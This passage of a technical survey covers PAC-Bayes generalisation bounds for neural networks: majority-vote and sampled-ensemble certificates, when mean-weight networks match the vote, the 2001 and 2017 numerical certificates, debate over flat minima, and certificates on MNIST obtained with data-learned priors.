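If every network outputs +1 or −1, the expected output F(x) is the share of Q's mass on networks that output +1 minus the share on networks that output −1. It is positive exactly when +1 has the larger share, so its sign is the majority vote. Multiplying F(x) by the correct label y gives yF(x) = 1 − 2e(x, y), where e(x, y) is the share of Q's mass on networks that misclassify x. The linear loss of the expected output, (1 − yF(x))/2, therefore equals e(x, y), and its average over examples is the Gibbs risk.

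Most neural networks output a real number, whose sign is the predicted label. The sign of the expected output can then differ from the majority vote. If three equally weighted networks output 10, −1 and −1, the expected output is 8/3, which is positive, but two of the three networks predict −1.

The factor-two bound does not hold for the sign of the average output. Suppose the correct label is always −1, 99% of the networks output −1 and the remaining 1% output 100. The Gibbs risk is 1% and the majority vote is always right, but the average output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so its sign is wrong on every input. With larger outputs, an even smaller share of wrong networks could make the sign wrong, so no fixed multiple of the Gibbs risk can bound its error.

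Limiting the outputs to between −1 and 1 is not enough by itself. If 10% of the networks output 1 and 90% output −0.1, the average is again 0.01, so its sign is wrong even though the Gibbs risk is only 10%.

With outputs in this range, a bound does hold if the linear loss replaces the 0-1 loss throughout. It takes two steps. First, the linear loss is a linear function of the output, so the average over Q of the networks' linear losses equals the linear loss of their average output F. Second, if the sign of F is wrong, then yF ≤ 0 and the linear loss of F is at least 1/2. Hence

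risk of the sign of F ≤ 2 · average over Q of the networks' expected linear loss.

The linear loss lies between 0 and 1, so the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem applies to it. Twice the kl inverse of the training value is then a certificate for the sign of F. Letarte and colleagues use this inequality for their networks. Germain and colleagues define the Gibbs risk of real-valued predictors as their expected linear loss, so the factor-two statement has the same form in both settings.

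In the example with outputs 1 and −0.1, the linear losses are 1 and 0.45. Their weighted average is 0.505, and doubling it gives 1.01, which correctly reflects that the averaged prediction may always be wrong. However, the linear loss also penalises correct outputs that are close to zero. If every network outputs 0.2 times the correct label everywhere, all its predictions are right, but its linear loss is 0.4 and the bound cannot fall below 0.8.

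A similar argument applies to networks that output probabilities for several classes. Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, distinguish two ways of combining such networks. The first averages the networks' probabilities for each class and outputs the class with the highest average. The second takes a majority vote among the networks' most probable classes.

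The bound of twice the Gibbs risk applies only to the majority vote, not to the prediction made by averaging the networks' probabilities. Suppose that, on an input with two possible classes, 99.7% of the networks give the correct class a probability of 0.501 and the other 0.3% give it 0. The average is 0.4995, so the averaged prediction is wrong, even though the Gibbs risk is 0.3% and the vote is right.

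For averaged probabilities, the appropriate loss is one minus the probability of the correct class. Its average over Q is one minus the average probability of that class. If the averaged prediction is wrong, the correct class has an average probability of at most 1/2, since otherwise no other class could match it, so the average loss is at least 1/2. The risk of the averaged prediction is therefore at most twice the expected loss, for any number of classes. This loss lies between 0 and 1, so it also has a PAC-Bayes-kl certificate.

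Multiplying the certificate for the randomised network's expected loss by four gives a bound on the majority vote's error. A network that misclassifies an example has a loss of at least 1/2 on it, so the Gibbs risk is at most twice the expected loss, and the vote's error is at most twice the Gibbs risk. A certificate for an ensemble is therefore incomplete without the loss it bounds and the rule that combines the networks.

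### Votes over a finite sample of networks

A Gaussian Q covers infinitely many networks, so in practice the majority vote uses T networks drawn from Q. This sampled vote is a different predictor from the majority vote over all of Q, and it has a different risk.

If networks with a share e of Q's mass are wrong on an example, the number of wrong networks among the T draws follows a binomial distribution with parameters T and e. This gives the average risk of the sampled vote, which is approximately as follows for the two examples above.

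| Networks in the vote | 51% wrong on a tenth of inputs | 40% wrong on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 40% |
| 101 | 5.8% | 2% |
| 10,001 | 9.8% | practically 0 |
| All of Q | 10% | 0 |

Adding networks helps in the second case and harms in the first. Hauptvogel and Igel give a formula for the favourable case, where the networks err independently, each with probability below one half. Under their formula, a majority vote over 1,001 networks that each err with probability 0.4 has a risk below two in a billion. They describe the assumption as idealised. Real networks tend to fail on the same hard inputs, so e is high on some inputs and low on others.

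The sampled vote approaches the full vote slowly on examples where the networks are almost evenly split. By Hoeffding's inequality, a vote of T sampled networks disagrees with the full vote on a two-class example with probability at most exp(−2T(1/2 − e)²). For e = 0.4, the bound is 0.14 with 100 networks and about two in a billion with 1,000. For e = 0.49, it is still 0.14 with 10,000 networks.

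The certificate does not depend on how close the two votes are. Once the T networks are drawn, they form a distribution of their own, with weight 1/T on each. The factor-two bound holds for this distribution as for any other, so

risk of the sampled vote ≤ 2 · (R(w₁) + … + R(w_T)) / T.

Each network is drawn from Q, so each R(w) has expected value R(Q). The risk of the sampled vote, averaged over the draw, is therefore at most 2R(Q) for every T. A predictor that draws T new networks for each input has this average as its risk, so the bound applies to it without further correction. For odd T, the factor is again 2T/(T + 1), which is 1 for a single network.

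Someone who draws the networks once and keeps them needs a statement about that particular draw. The true errors R(w₁), …, R(w_T) are independent numbers between 0 and 1 with mean R(Q). By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ' over the draw, their average exceeds R(Q) by at most √(ln(1/δ')/2T). Hence

risk of the sampled vote ≤ 2R(Q) + 2√( ln(1/δ') / 2T ).

For δ' = 0.05, the additional term is about 0.245 with 100 networks and 0.024 with 10,000. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 60,000 networks. If the bound on R(Q) fails with probability at most δ, the whole statement holds with probability at least 1 − δ − δ'. In the running example, the certificate of 32.4% for the full vote rises to 56.8% for 100 networks and 34.8% for 10,000. The binary kl form of Hoeffding's inequality lowers the 56.8% to 51.6%.

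This term is usually pessimistic because it allows for a Q in which some networks are perfect and others always wrong, so an unlucky draw could have an average error far above R(Q). If the true errors of the networks hardly differ, their average is close to R(Q) even for small T. But the learner does not know the true errors and cannot use this in the certificate without further evidence. The statement no longer holds with the same δ' if someone draws many sets of T networks and keeps the set that performs best on the data.

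Bastian and colleagues describe another bound on the full vote, which uses the binomial probability that at least half of N networks drawn from Q err on a new example. Where the full vote errs, each drawn network is wrong with probability at least 1/2, so at least half of the N are wrong with probability at least 1/2. The risk of the vote is therefore at most twice the binomial probability. For N = 1 this is the ordinary factor-two bound. As N grows, errors that the majority would outvote contribute less to this probability.

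The drawback is a larger complexity term, because the random object is now a set of N networks and its KL is N times as large. In the running example, N = 10 raises the KL from 5,000 to 50,000 and the budget c to about 0.91. Even if the binomial quantity were zero on the training data, the kl inverse would be 0.60, so the doubled bound would exceed 1. The KL was much smaller in Leblanc and Germain's experiments, but the binomial certificates were still looser than the factor-two ones on both datasets above. They were 51.4% against 46.9% on Adult and 42.8% against 40.2% on CODRNA.

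### Where the mean-weight network equals the vote

A linear classifier, the simplest neural network, outputs the sign of w·x, the weighted sum of its inputs. For this classifier, the network with the mean weights makes exactly the same predictions as the majority vote.

Let Q be an isotropic Gaussian with mean w, meaning that every weight has the same variance, here 1, and the weights are independent. For a draw v from Q, the sum v·x is Gaussian with mean w·x and standard deviation ‖x‖, the length of x. The probability that it is positive is the standard normal distribution function at w·x/‖x‖. Twice this probability minus one is the expected output:

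F(x) = erf( w·x / (√2 ‖x‖) ).

The error function erf has the same sign as its argument, so F(x) has the same sign as w·x. This means the majority vote over Q gives every input the same label as the classifier with the mean weights w. Twice the Gibbs certificate is therefore an upper bound on the error of an ordinary linear classifier, which predicts without sampling weights.

This holds for every Q that is symmetric about w, not only for a Gaussian, as *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Linear Classifiers* (Germain, Lacasse and colleagues, 2009) points out. Each draw v has an equally likely mirror image, 2w − v. The products v·x and (2w − v)·x add up to 2w·x, so at least one of them has the same sign as w·x. At least half the mass of Q therefore agrees with the mean classifier. For a Gaussian, both v and its mirror image agree with it for some draws, so the majority is strict.

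Langford and Shawe-Taylor had used a similar pairing in 2002 with a less symmetric Q. They took a standard Gaussian as the prior and left it unchanged in all directions perpendicular to w. Along w, they kept only the part of the Gaussian beyond a threshold μ. Reversing the perpendicular part of a draw gives its equally likely partner, and again at least one of the two agrees with w. The KL is the logarithm of one over the Gaussian probability beyond μ, however many weights the classifier has. (Langford mentions on his page *prediction bounds* that a later tutorial fixes a small bug in the paper. The pairing argument is complete as given here.)

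The 2009 version with two isotropic Gaussians is simpler. If the prior has mean zero, the KL is ‖w‖²/2. The probability that the randomised classifier errs on an example is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds ‖w‖Γ. Here Γ = yw·x/(‖w‖‖x‖) is the normalised margin, which measures how far the example is from the decision boundary.

Multiplying w by a positive constant leaves the mean classifier unchanged but changes Q and therefore the certificate. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, all with a margin of 0.25, and δ = 0.05.

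| Length of w | Training error of the randomised classifier | KL | Certificate for the mean classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.159 | 8 | 0.458 |
| 8 | 0.023 | 32 | 0.182 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 50 | 0.153 |
| 12 | 0.001 | 72 | 0.165 |

All four rows concern the same deterministic classifier. Shortening w makes the noise larger relative to the weights, which raises the training error, while lengthening w raises the KL. Since the theorem holds for all Q at once, the learner can try every length and report the lowest certificate. The proof uses the randomised classifier, but nobody needs to run it.

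Doubling works well here because the training error is nearly zero. With many training errors, it makes the bound much looser, as Langford and Shawe-Taylor note. They therefore also proved a bound that adds a small ε to the error instead of doubling it. This bound has a larger complexity term, so neither bound is better in every case.

The majority vote also equals the classifier with the mean weights in a deep network if Q randomises only the last layer, because the output is linear in those weights. The learner must then fix all earlier layers without using the data on which it computes the bound.

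### Where the two part

The argument fails once two layers are random. Consider a network with one input x and two weights, whose output is the sign of w₁·w₂·x. Let Q put half its mass on the weights (3, −1) and half on (−1, 3). At x = 1 the product is −3 in both cases, so every draw outputs −1. The mean of the two weight vectors is (1, 1), so the network with the mean weights outputs +1.

If x always equals 1 and the correct label is −1, the Gibbs risk and the risk of the vote are both zero, while the mean-weight network is always wrong. The Gibbs certificate can also be low. If the prior spreads its mass evenly over 100 weight vectors that include these two, the KL is ln 50, about 3.9. With 55,000 examples, no training errors and δ = 0.05, the certificate is about 0.0002.

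The pairing argument fails here even though this Q is symmetric about its mean. It requires the outputs of two mirrored networks to add up to twice the output of the mean network, which holds only if the output is linear in the weights. Here the outputs before taking signs are −3 and −3, which add up to −6, while twice the mean network's output is 2. Both networks compute the sign of −3x with different weights, but averaging those weights gives a network that computes a different function.

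In this small network, the vote and the mean-weight network agree under the usual Gaussian with independent weights. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that w₁ and w₂ are positive, then w₁w₂ is positive with probability 1/2 + 2(p₁ − 1/2)(p₂ − 1/2), which exceeds one half exactly when the means of the two weights have the same sign. Independence does not guarantee agreement in general. In the ten-unit example at the start, the weights were independent Gaussians and the vote was always right, but the mean-weight network was wrong on every input.

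Leblanc and Germain's formula holds for any single classifier, including the mean-weight network, provided that a and b differ, where a is now the average share of Q's mass that errs where that classifier errs. For the vote, a is at least 1/2 by definition. The mean-weight network has no such guarantee, since a can take any value and is zero in the two-weight example. If at least a share s of the mass errs wherever the mean-weight network errs, the network's risk is at most R(Q)/s, by the same argument as for the vote. Establishing such an s requires information about how the outputs vary with the weights, such as a margin or a smoothness condition.

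## First numerical certificates: small networks in 2001, MNIST in 2017

Langford and Caruana computed the first PAC-Bayes certificates for neural networks in 2001, the year of the first version of the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem. Their paper, *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, certified networks with two hidden units. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy did the same for networks with many more weights than training examples. Both pairs trained an ordinary network, built a Gaussian Q around it and certified the randomised network.

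### Two hidden units and 100 examples

The 2001 bound covers a distribution over networks built from the trained network, not the trained network itself, which is why the title includes "(Not)". To keep the KL small, each weight should carry as much noise as possible without raising the network's error much.

Langford and Caruana chose the noise variance for each weight by a sensitivity search. They added noise to one weight at a time, holding the others fixed, and looked for the variance that lowered the training accuracy by a set amount, 5% in one experiment and 1% in the other. Because noise on all the weights at once lowers accuracy more than noise on one, they then shrank all the variances by a common factor until the total loss of accuracy was back at the target. The prior was a Gaussian centred at zero with the same variance for every weight.

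One task was artificial, with 25 inputs, 24 of them noise, and 100 training examples for a network with about fifty weights. The other used the Adult census data, with 200 training examples. Even a network with two hidden units could overfit samples this small.

For comparison, Langford and Caruana computed the bound they considered the tightest known for the deterministic network, which depends on the margins and the sizes of the weights. It reached values of 100 and more, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bounds for the randomised network were two to three orders of magnitude lower. They conceded that the comparison was not quite fair, because a kl inverse stays below 1 however large the budget is. They therefore also plotted the numerator of the budget, which is the KL plus the logarithmic terms, and on the artificial task it stayed below the number of examples. This is a modest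 achievement, since a budget just under 1 gives a bound of 0.63 even without training errors, which is worse than guessing.

The noise reduced accuracy only slightly. On Adult, the randomised network's true error was typically about 0.5% above the trained network's, half the increase the search had allowed on the training data. The bound also gave a rough indication of when to stop training. It was lowest after about 12,000 presentations of training examples on both tasks, while the true error was lowest after about 6,000 on the artificial task and 18,000 on Adult.

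The sensitivity search fails for large networks. Dziugaite and Roy point out that a single weight among hundreds of thousands often has a negligible effect on the training error, so testing weights one at a time does not show which ones matter.

### From a trained network to a distribution

Dziugaite and Roy replaced the search with gradient descent on the bound. They turned MNIST into a two-class problem by giving the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other. Starting from random weights w₀, they trained each network for 20 passes through the 55,000 images with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which brought the training error to almost zero. They then initialised the means of Q at the SGD solution and the variance of each weight at the weight's absolute value.

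They centred the prior at w₀ rather than at zero, which is valid because w₀ does not depend on the data. They report that this led to much better bounds, and they explain the improvement by the symmetries of a network. Exchanging two hidden units, together with their connections, changes the weight vector but not the function. A layer of 600 units has 600! such arrangements, and a prior centred at zero gives them all equal density. Since Q is concentrated around one arrangement, the KL is larger, even though the choice of arrangement does not affect any prediction.

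Spreading Q evenly over all the arrangements would remove this penalty. The reduction is at most the logarithm of the number of arrangements, about 3,240 for 600 units, but Dziugaite and Roy saw no tractable way to compute it. Random initialisation already favours one arrangement, and if SGD mostly keeps that arrangement, a prior centred at the initial weights w₀ avoids much of the penalty.

*PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space* (Honavar, Keshri and colleagues, 2026) splits the KL divergence between the posterior Q and the prior P exactly into two parts. The first is the divergence between the distributions over functions that Q and P produce, and the second is the average divergence between Q and P among weight vectors that compute the same function. Only the first part affects predictions, and it equals the smallest KL of any posterior with the same distribution over functions as Q. The formula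 does not by itself make either part easy to compute for a large network.

The prior also needs a variance λ, common to all weights. For a given Q, the KL is smallest when λ is the average over the weights of σᵢ² + (μᵢ − w₀ᵢ)², where w₀ᵢ is the initial value of weight i. This value depends on the data, so the theorem does not allow it directly. Dziugaite and Roy used a union bound instead, as Langford and Caruana had. They restricted λ to the values

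λⱼ = 0.1 · exp(−j/100), for j = 1, 2, 3, …,

and gave the bound for each j the failure probability 6δ/(π²j²). These probabilities add up to δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ all the bounds hold at once and the learner may pick the best.

This choice adds 2 ln j + ln(π²/6) to the numerator of the budget. At their starting value of λ = exp(−6), j is about 370 and the added term is about 12. Fixing λ in advance could have added far more, because with 471,000 weights, a variance 10% above or below the best value increases the KL by more than 1,000. Neighbouring values on the grid differ by only 1%.

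The last step is to adjust the means, the variances and λ together so that the bound becomes small. The 0-1 loss has no useful gradient, so they replaced it with the logistic loss, scaled to be at least 1 whenever the label is wrong. They also replaced the kl inverse with Pinsker's form, whose gradient remains useful where the bound is large. The objective was

average logistic loss over Q + √(c/2),

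where c is the budget, including the price of choosing λ. At each of 200,000 steps, they drew one noisy copy of the weights and followed the gradient computed from it. These substitutions affect only the search for Q, so the final certificate can still use the 0-1 loss and the exact inverse.

### Two inversions

Dziugaite and Roy estimated the training error r(Q) by drawing 150,000 weight vectors from the finished Q and averaging their errors on the training set. The theorem requires r(Q) itself, so they first turned the estimate r̂ into an upper bound. With probability at least 1 − δ' over the draws,

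r(Q) ≤ kl⁻¹( r̂, ln(2/δ')/150,000 ).

For δ' = 0.01 the budget of this first inversion is 0.000035. An observed average of 0.0266, for instance, becomes 0.0280. The second inversion takes this upper bound as its training error and uses the PAC-Bayes budget:

R(Q) ≤ kl⁻¹( upper bound on r(Q), c ).

Inserting an upper bound on the training error keeps the certificate valid because the kl inverse increases with its first argument. The first inversion fails with probability at most 0.01 and the second with probability at most 0.025, so the certificate holds with probability at least 0.965. Sampling adds only 0.001 to 0.002 to the training error. More draws would reduce this further, but only more data or a smaller KL can reduce c.

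The network they call T-600 has one hidden layer of 600 units. Its training error after the first inversion is 0.028 and its KL is 5,144. They used an older version of the theorem with ln(n/δ) in the numerator and n − 1 in the denominator. Together with the price of choosing λ, the logarithmic terms come to about 27 if λ stays near its starting value. Hence

c ≈ (5,144 + 27)/54,999 ≈ 0.094.

The binary kl between 0.028 and 0.161 is 0.094, so the Gibbs risk is at most 16.1%. Pinsker's inequality would have given a bound of 0.028 + √0.047, or about 24.5%.

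The randomised network had an error of 3.4% on test images, so the certificate is almost five times the test error. Nearly all of the excess comes from the KL. Even with no training errors, the same KL would give a bound of 9.0%. To certify 5% at the present training error, the KL would have to fall to about 300. A bound computed from held-out images was around 3%, far below the PAC-Bayes value, so Dziugaite and Roy described their result as demonstrating nontrivial generalisation but not explaining its full extent.

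The bound for the majority vote over Q is twice the certificate, 32.2%. This is still better than guessing, as are the majority-vote bounds for all six architectures trained on the real labels.

| Units in the hidden layers | Weights | KL | Test error, randomised network | Certificate | Doubled, for the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 471,000 | 5,144 | 0.034 | 0.161 | 0.322 |
| 1,200 | 943,000 | 5,977 | 0.035 | 0.179 | 0.358 |
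| 300, 300 | 326,000 | 5,791 | 0.034 | 0.170 | 0.340 |
| 600, 600 | 832,000 | 6,534 | 0.033 | 0.186 | 0.372 |
| 1,200, 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 0.035 | 0.223 | 0.446 |
| 600, 600, 600 | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 0.032 | 0.201 | 0.402 |

The largest network has five times as many weights as T-600 but only 1.7 times the KL divergence. Its test error is practically the same, but its certificate is clearly worse.

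With random labels, the 600-unit network could keep its training error low only with a narrow Q far from the prior, and the KL rose to 201,131. Pinsker's margin √(c/2) alone is then 1.352, and the exact kl inverse, which is always below 1, would be about 0.99. Both values are useless, as they should be for a predictor with a test error of 50.3%. Dziugaite and Roy remark that the optimisation would ideally have let the training error rise to nearly 50% and the KL fall to nearly zero, but it stopped at a training error of 11.2%.

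None of these certificates covers a deterministic network. The SGD solution behind T-600 had a test error of 1.8%, about half that of the randomised network, but no bound. The network with the mean weights of the final Q has no bound either, and it differs from the SGD solution because the optimisation moved the means. Dziugaite and Roy left open what error this mean network has and how widely errors vary across networks drawn from Q. They expected that going from randomised networks back to deterministic ones might require additional structure.

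### Do flat regions explain the result?

Alquier calls the 2017 certificates a milestone, and they revived interest in PAC-Bayes bounds. They are also relevant to Dziugaite and Roy's hypothesis that SGD finds good solutions only inside flat regions. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had already argued in 1997 that a network at a flat minimum is simpler, in the sense of description length, because its weights can be written with fewer digits.

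The certificates support part of the hypothesis by showing that a broad region with an average training error of about 3% exists near each SGD solution. To check how near, Dziugaite and Roy drew 10,000 weight vectors from Q and found that, for the real labels, the SGD solution was closer to the mean of Q than any of them. This test is easy to pass in high dimensions. With 471,000 weights, almost every draw lies about 686 standard deviations from the mean, so a solution that is off by 0.9 standard deviations in every weight would still pass. It remained open whether SGD necessarily leads to such regions, and Dziugaite and Roy suspected that this might require labels with almost no noise.

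*Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation* (Pitas, 2019) examined the parts of this recipe separately. It argued that measuring the flatness of a minimum requires keeping the mean of Q there, because a Q with a different mean measures the flatness of a different minimum. On MNIST, moving the centre of the prior from zero to the random initialisation turned vacuous bounds into useful ones. Optimising a separate variance for each weight barely improved on the bounds from a Q and P with one common variance. With a common variance λ, the KL is ‖μ − w₀‖²/(2λ), the squared distance from the initialisation divided by twice the variance. The bound therefore depends on the distance travelled during training as well as on flatness, which determines how large the variance can be before the training error rises. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs,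 all of the bounds were vacuous.

Flatness is also hard to define on its own. In a tiny network with output w₂·max(0, w₁x), the weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function. Noise with standard deviation 0.1 hardly disturbs the first network, but it reverses the sign of w₂ in the second in 16% of draws. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, acknowledge this problem but still defend the flat-region account. They replace curvature at a point with the volume of good solutions nearby, and treat PAC-Bayes bounds as the rigorous counterpart of this idea. A fixed prior sets a scale for the noise, but it also gives the two equivalent networks different certificates, so the certificate depends on the choice of weights as well as the function they compute.

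A flat minimum can overfit, too. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) constructs arbitrarily flat solutions that fit any labels, including noisy ones. It does so by making the network's outputs ever more extreme, since the logistic loss levels off as the outputs move towards the given labels. With a prior of fixed width, this does not improve a PAC-Bayes bound, because the growing weights move away from the prior and raise the KL. This suggests that flatness should be considered together with distance from the prior.

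In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often, among many trained networks, one that was both less sharp and less complex than another had the larger gap between training and test loss. This was rare in most of their settings when they used suitable measures. Sharpness under substantial noise often predicted the gap much better than curvature at the minimum, which fits the PAC-Bayes account, where Q has a finite width. Measuring complexity from a network's outputs was more reliable than measuring it from its weights. Some groups of networks remained unexplained. An earlier large study had merged sharpness and complexity into a single number and found only weak correlations, and Cheng and colleagues think the merging may have lost information.

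The effect of dataset size is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of MNIST, among other tasks. All the networks fit the smallest subset, so they are all minima of its training loss. The paper estimated the volume of the low-loss region around each minimum, using that subset's loss, by moving away from the minimum in 500 random directions. The network trained only on the smallest subset had the largest volume and the worst test accuracy. The networks trained on more data had much smaller volumes and generalised far better.

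This is consistent with PAC-Bayes theorems, which give a sharp minimum a high upper bound on its error but allow the error itself to be low. It does show that flatness cannot explain why more data helps. Fan and colleagues conclude that, for a given training set, flat minima generalise better than most sharp ones, while a few sharp ones, which training is unlikely to find, generalise better still. More data shrinks the flat regions that generalise badly, until the better solutions occupy the relatively large regions.

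Volume may also matter even if SGD contributes nothing special. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, estimated how many settings of a network's weights fit the training data at each level of test accuracy. They used networks with weights of plus or minus one and training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. A learner that guessed weights at random until the training error was zero would get the most common accuracy among the fitting networks. SGD did better than this, but its advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. If the trend continues, a typical solution is already good when data are plentiful, and the architecture accounts for more of the generalisation than SGD's preference for flat regions does.

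The sharpest criticism concerns how well the bounds explain generalisation. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, computed a common PAC-Bayes measure, based on the trained weights, for the same architecture on three image datasets. Its values for MNIST and CIFAR-10 were nearly identical, although CIFAR-10 is much harder and the test errors differed widely. They also found that such measures are typically insensitive to wrong labels. By contrast, Dziugaite and Roy, who optimised Q anew in each run, obtained a KL 39 times as large with random labels as with true ones. Zhang and Louis also computed a bound based on the probability that random weights fit the training data, and it ranked the datasets correctly. That bound ignores the training algorithm, so it cannot explain any effect of SGD.

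In *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) prove a related result. For most PAC-Bayes bounds, including the kl bound, the best value over all Q depends only on how the prior spreads its mass over training errors, so the geometry of weight space has no further effect. A low bound therefore requires a prior that already puts enough mass on networks with few training errors.

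T-600, for example, has an average training error of at most 0.028, so by Markov's inequality Q gives probability at least 1/2 to networks with a training error of at most 0.056. A KL of 5,144 is then possible only if the prior gives such networks a probability of at least e^(−10,300). By comparison, labelling the 55,000 images by coin flips would reach the same error with a probability of only about e^(−26,000). Adding Gaussian noise to random initial weights is therefore far more likely to produce a network that fits the real MNIST labels this well than one that fits a random labelling equally well. The certificate depends on this difference but does not explain it, which is why Picard-Weibel and colleagues doubt that bounds of this kind explain generalisation.

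## Training for the certificate: MNIST and CIFAR-10

Dziugaite and Roy's certificates were about five times the test error, mainly because the KL was in the thousands. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues narrowed this gap by changing the training objective and the prior. They used ten-class MNIST and CIFAR-10, where Pitas had found only vacuous bounds. The new prior made far more difference than the new objectives, and most of the later criticism concerns the prior.

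### Three training objectives

Each objective is an explicit upper bound on the kl inverse, and gradient descent can minimise this bound over the means and standard deviations of Q. Let q be the training loss of Q, p its true loss and c the upper bound on kl(q‖p) given by the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem.

The classic objective follows from Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)², and is essentially the one Dziugaite and Roy used:

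f_classic = q + √(c/2).

The other two objectives start from the refined inequality kl(q‖p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p), which holds for p above q. Together with the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem it gives

p ≤ q + √(2pc).

The unknown p appears on both sides. This is a quadratic inequality in √p, and solving it gives the quadratic objective:

f_quad = ( √(q + c/2) + √(c/2) )².

The lambda objective, based on a 2017 bound by Thiemann and colleagues, removes the square root instead. For any λ > 0, √(2pc) is at most ½(λp + 2c/λ). Collecting the terms in p gives, for λ between 0 and 2,

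f_lambda = q/(1 − λ/2) + c/( λ(1 − λ/2) ).

This bound holds for all such λ at once, so training can alternate between improving Q and improving λ without lowering the confidence level. At the best λ, the bound equals the quadratic bound, so any difference in results between the two objectives comes from how training proceeds and not from the bounds.

The two inequalities coincide when 2 = 1/(2p), which gives p = 1/4. Below this point, the quadratic bound is tighter than the classic one. For q = 0.02 and c = 0.01, the quadratic bound is 0.052, the classic bound is 0.091 and the exact kl inverse is 0.047. Above p = 1/4, the classic bound is tighter. For q = 0.30 and the same c, the quadratic bound is 0.388 and the classic bound is 0.371.

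The objectives also differ in how heavily they penalise the KL. When c is small, the bound exceeds the training loss by about √(2qc) for the quadratic objective and exactly √(c/2) for the classic one. At a training loss of 0.06, the classic objective puts about twice as much weight on the KL, so training with it tends to keep Q closer to the prior and result in a higher training loss.

### From cross-entropy to error rates

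Dziugaite and Roy had trained with the logistic loss in place of the 0-1 loss. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues instead used the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The theorem applies only to losses between 0 and 1, but the cross-entropy has no upper limit, so they raised every probability below 0.00001 to that value and divided the loss by ln(100,000), about 11.5. The result is called the bounded cross-entropy.

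Q starts equal to P. As in the 2017 work, each training step draws one noisy copy of the weights and uses its gradient to adjust the means and standard deviations.

The training objective is a bound on the bounded cross-entropy, which is not an error rate. It could be converted into a bound on the error rate, because the network gives the correct class of a misclassified image a probability of at most 1/2, so the bounded loss on that image is at least ln 2/11.5, or about 0.06. The error rate is therefore at most 16.6 times the bounded loss. In one of the MNIST runs, the certificate for the bounded loss was 0.0146, which would give an error bound no better than 0.24.

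For the same Q, the 0-1 loss certificate computed after training is 0.0279. As in 2017, this is valid because the loss used in training affects only which Q is found. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues computed the 0-1 certificates with the exact kl inverse for all three objectives. They estimated the training error from 150,000 draws with the nested inversion of 2017, and the resulting certificates hold with probability 0.965.

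### Priors learned on part of the data

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues compared a random prior with a learned one. The random prior is a Gaussian centred at the random initial weights. For the learned prior, they first trained an ordinary network on part of the training data (half of it for MNIST) and centred the Gaussian at the resulting weights. They found that this network overfitted easily, so they trained it with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training.

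The images that shaped the prior must stay out of the bound. If the prior uses m of the n examples, the theorem becomes

kl( r′(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√(n − m)/δ) ] / (n − m),

where r′(Q) is the training error on the other n − m examples. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) gives this version and traces the technique to Seeger. It is valid because, once the first part of the data has fixed P, the second part is a fresh sample that P does not depend on. Q may still depend on all n examples, since the theorem holds for every Q. On MNIST, 30,000 images therefore train the prior, all 60,000 train Q, and 30,000 enter the bound.

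An alternative is to learn the prior from all the data with a differentially private method, meaning one whose output hardly depends on any single example. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) proves that a prior mean learned this way gives a valid but looser bound. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same architecture. The lowest certificate from the private prior was 0.21, for a randomised network with a test error of 0.12. They point out that the training method used for the private prior satisfies the privacy condition only as training time goes to infinity. Alquier notes that splitting the sample removes the need to check this condition.

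The prior's width and the training settings came from a grid search that kept the run with the best certificate. This amounts to choosing among several priors after seeing the data, so it requires a union bound, which adds ln C to the numerator for C combinations. With 30,000 images, even 42 million combinations would raise the budget by only 0.0006.

### Results on MNIST

The fully connected network had two hidden layers of 600 units. The convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, had four layers. These are the results for the quadratic objective:

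| Network and prior | Certificate, randomised network | Test error, randomised network | Test error, mean weights | Test error, vote of 100 | Doubled certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, random | 0.3155 | 0.0921 | 0.0558 | 0.0572 | 0.631 |
| Fully connected, learned | 0.0279 | 0.0202 | 0.0186 | 0.0189 | 0.056 |
| Convolutional, random | 0.2165 | 0.0513 | 0.0257 | 0.0261 | 0.433 |
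| Convolutional, learned | 0.0155 | 0.0104 | 0.0105 | 0.0104 | 0.031 |

Learning the prior lowered the fully connected network's certificate by a factor of eleven, and the KL divided by n fell from 0.1383 to 0.0010. The choice of objective had little effect on the certificate by comparison. With the random prior, the quadratic, lambda and classic objectives gave certificates of 0.3155, 0.3275 and 0.3304. The test errors of the randomised networks differed much more, at 9.2%, 7.3% and 14.1%.

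With the random prior, the mean-weight network and the vote made about 40% fewer errors than the randomised network, because the noise in the weights was large enough to cause errors that averaging removes. The randomised network nevertheless has the strongest guarantee, a certificate of 0.3155. The certificate for the vote over all of Q is twice that, 0.631, which is eleven times the test error of the sampled vote. A certificate for a fixed vote of 100 networks needs a further allowance for sampling. The mean-weight network was the most accurate but has no certificate. With the learned prior, the three predictors made almost the same number of errors, but the randomised network's certificate still does not apply directly to the other two.

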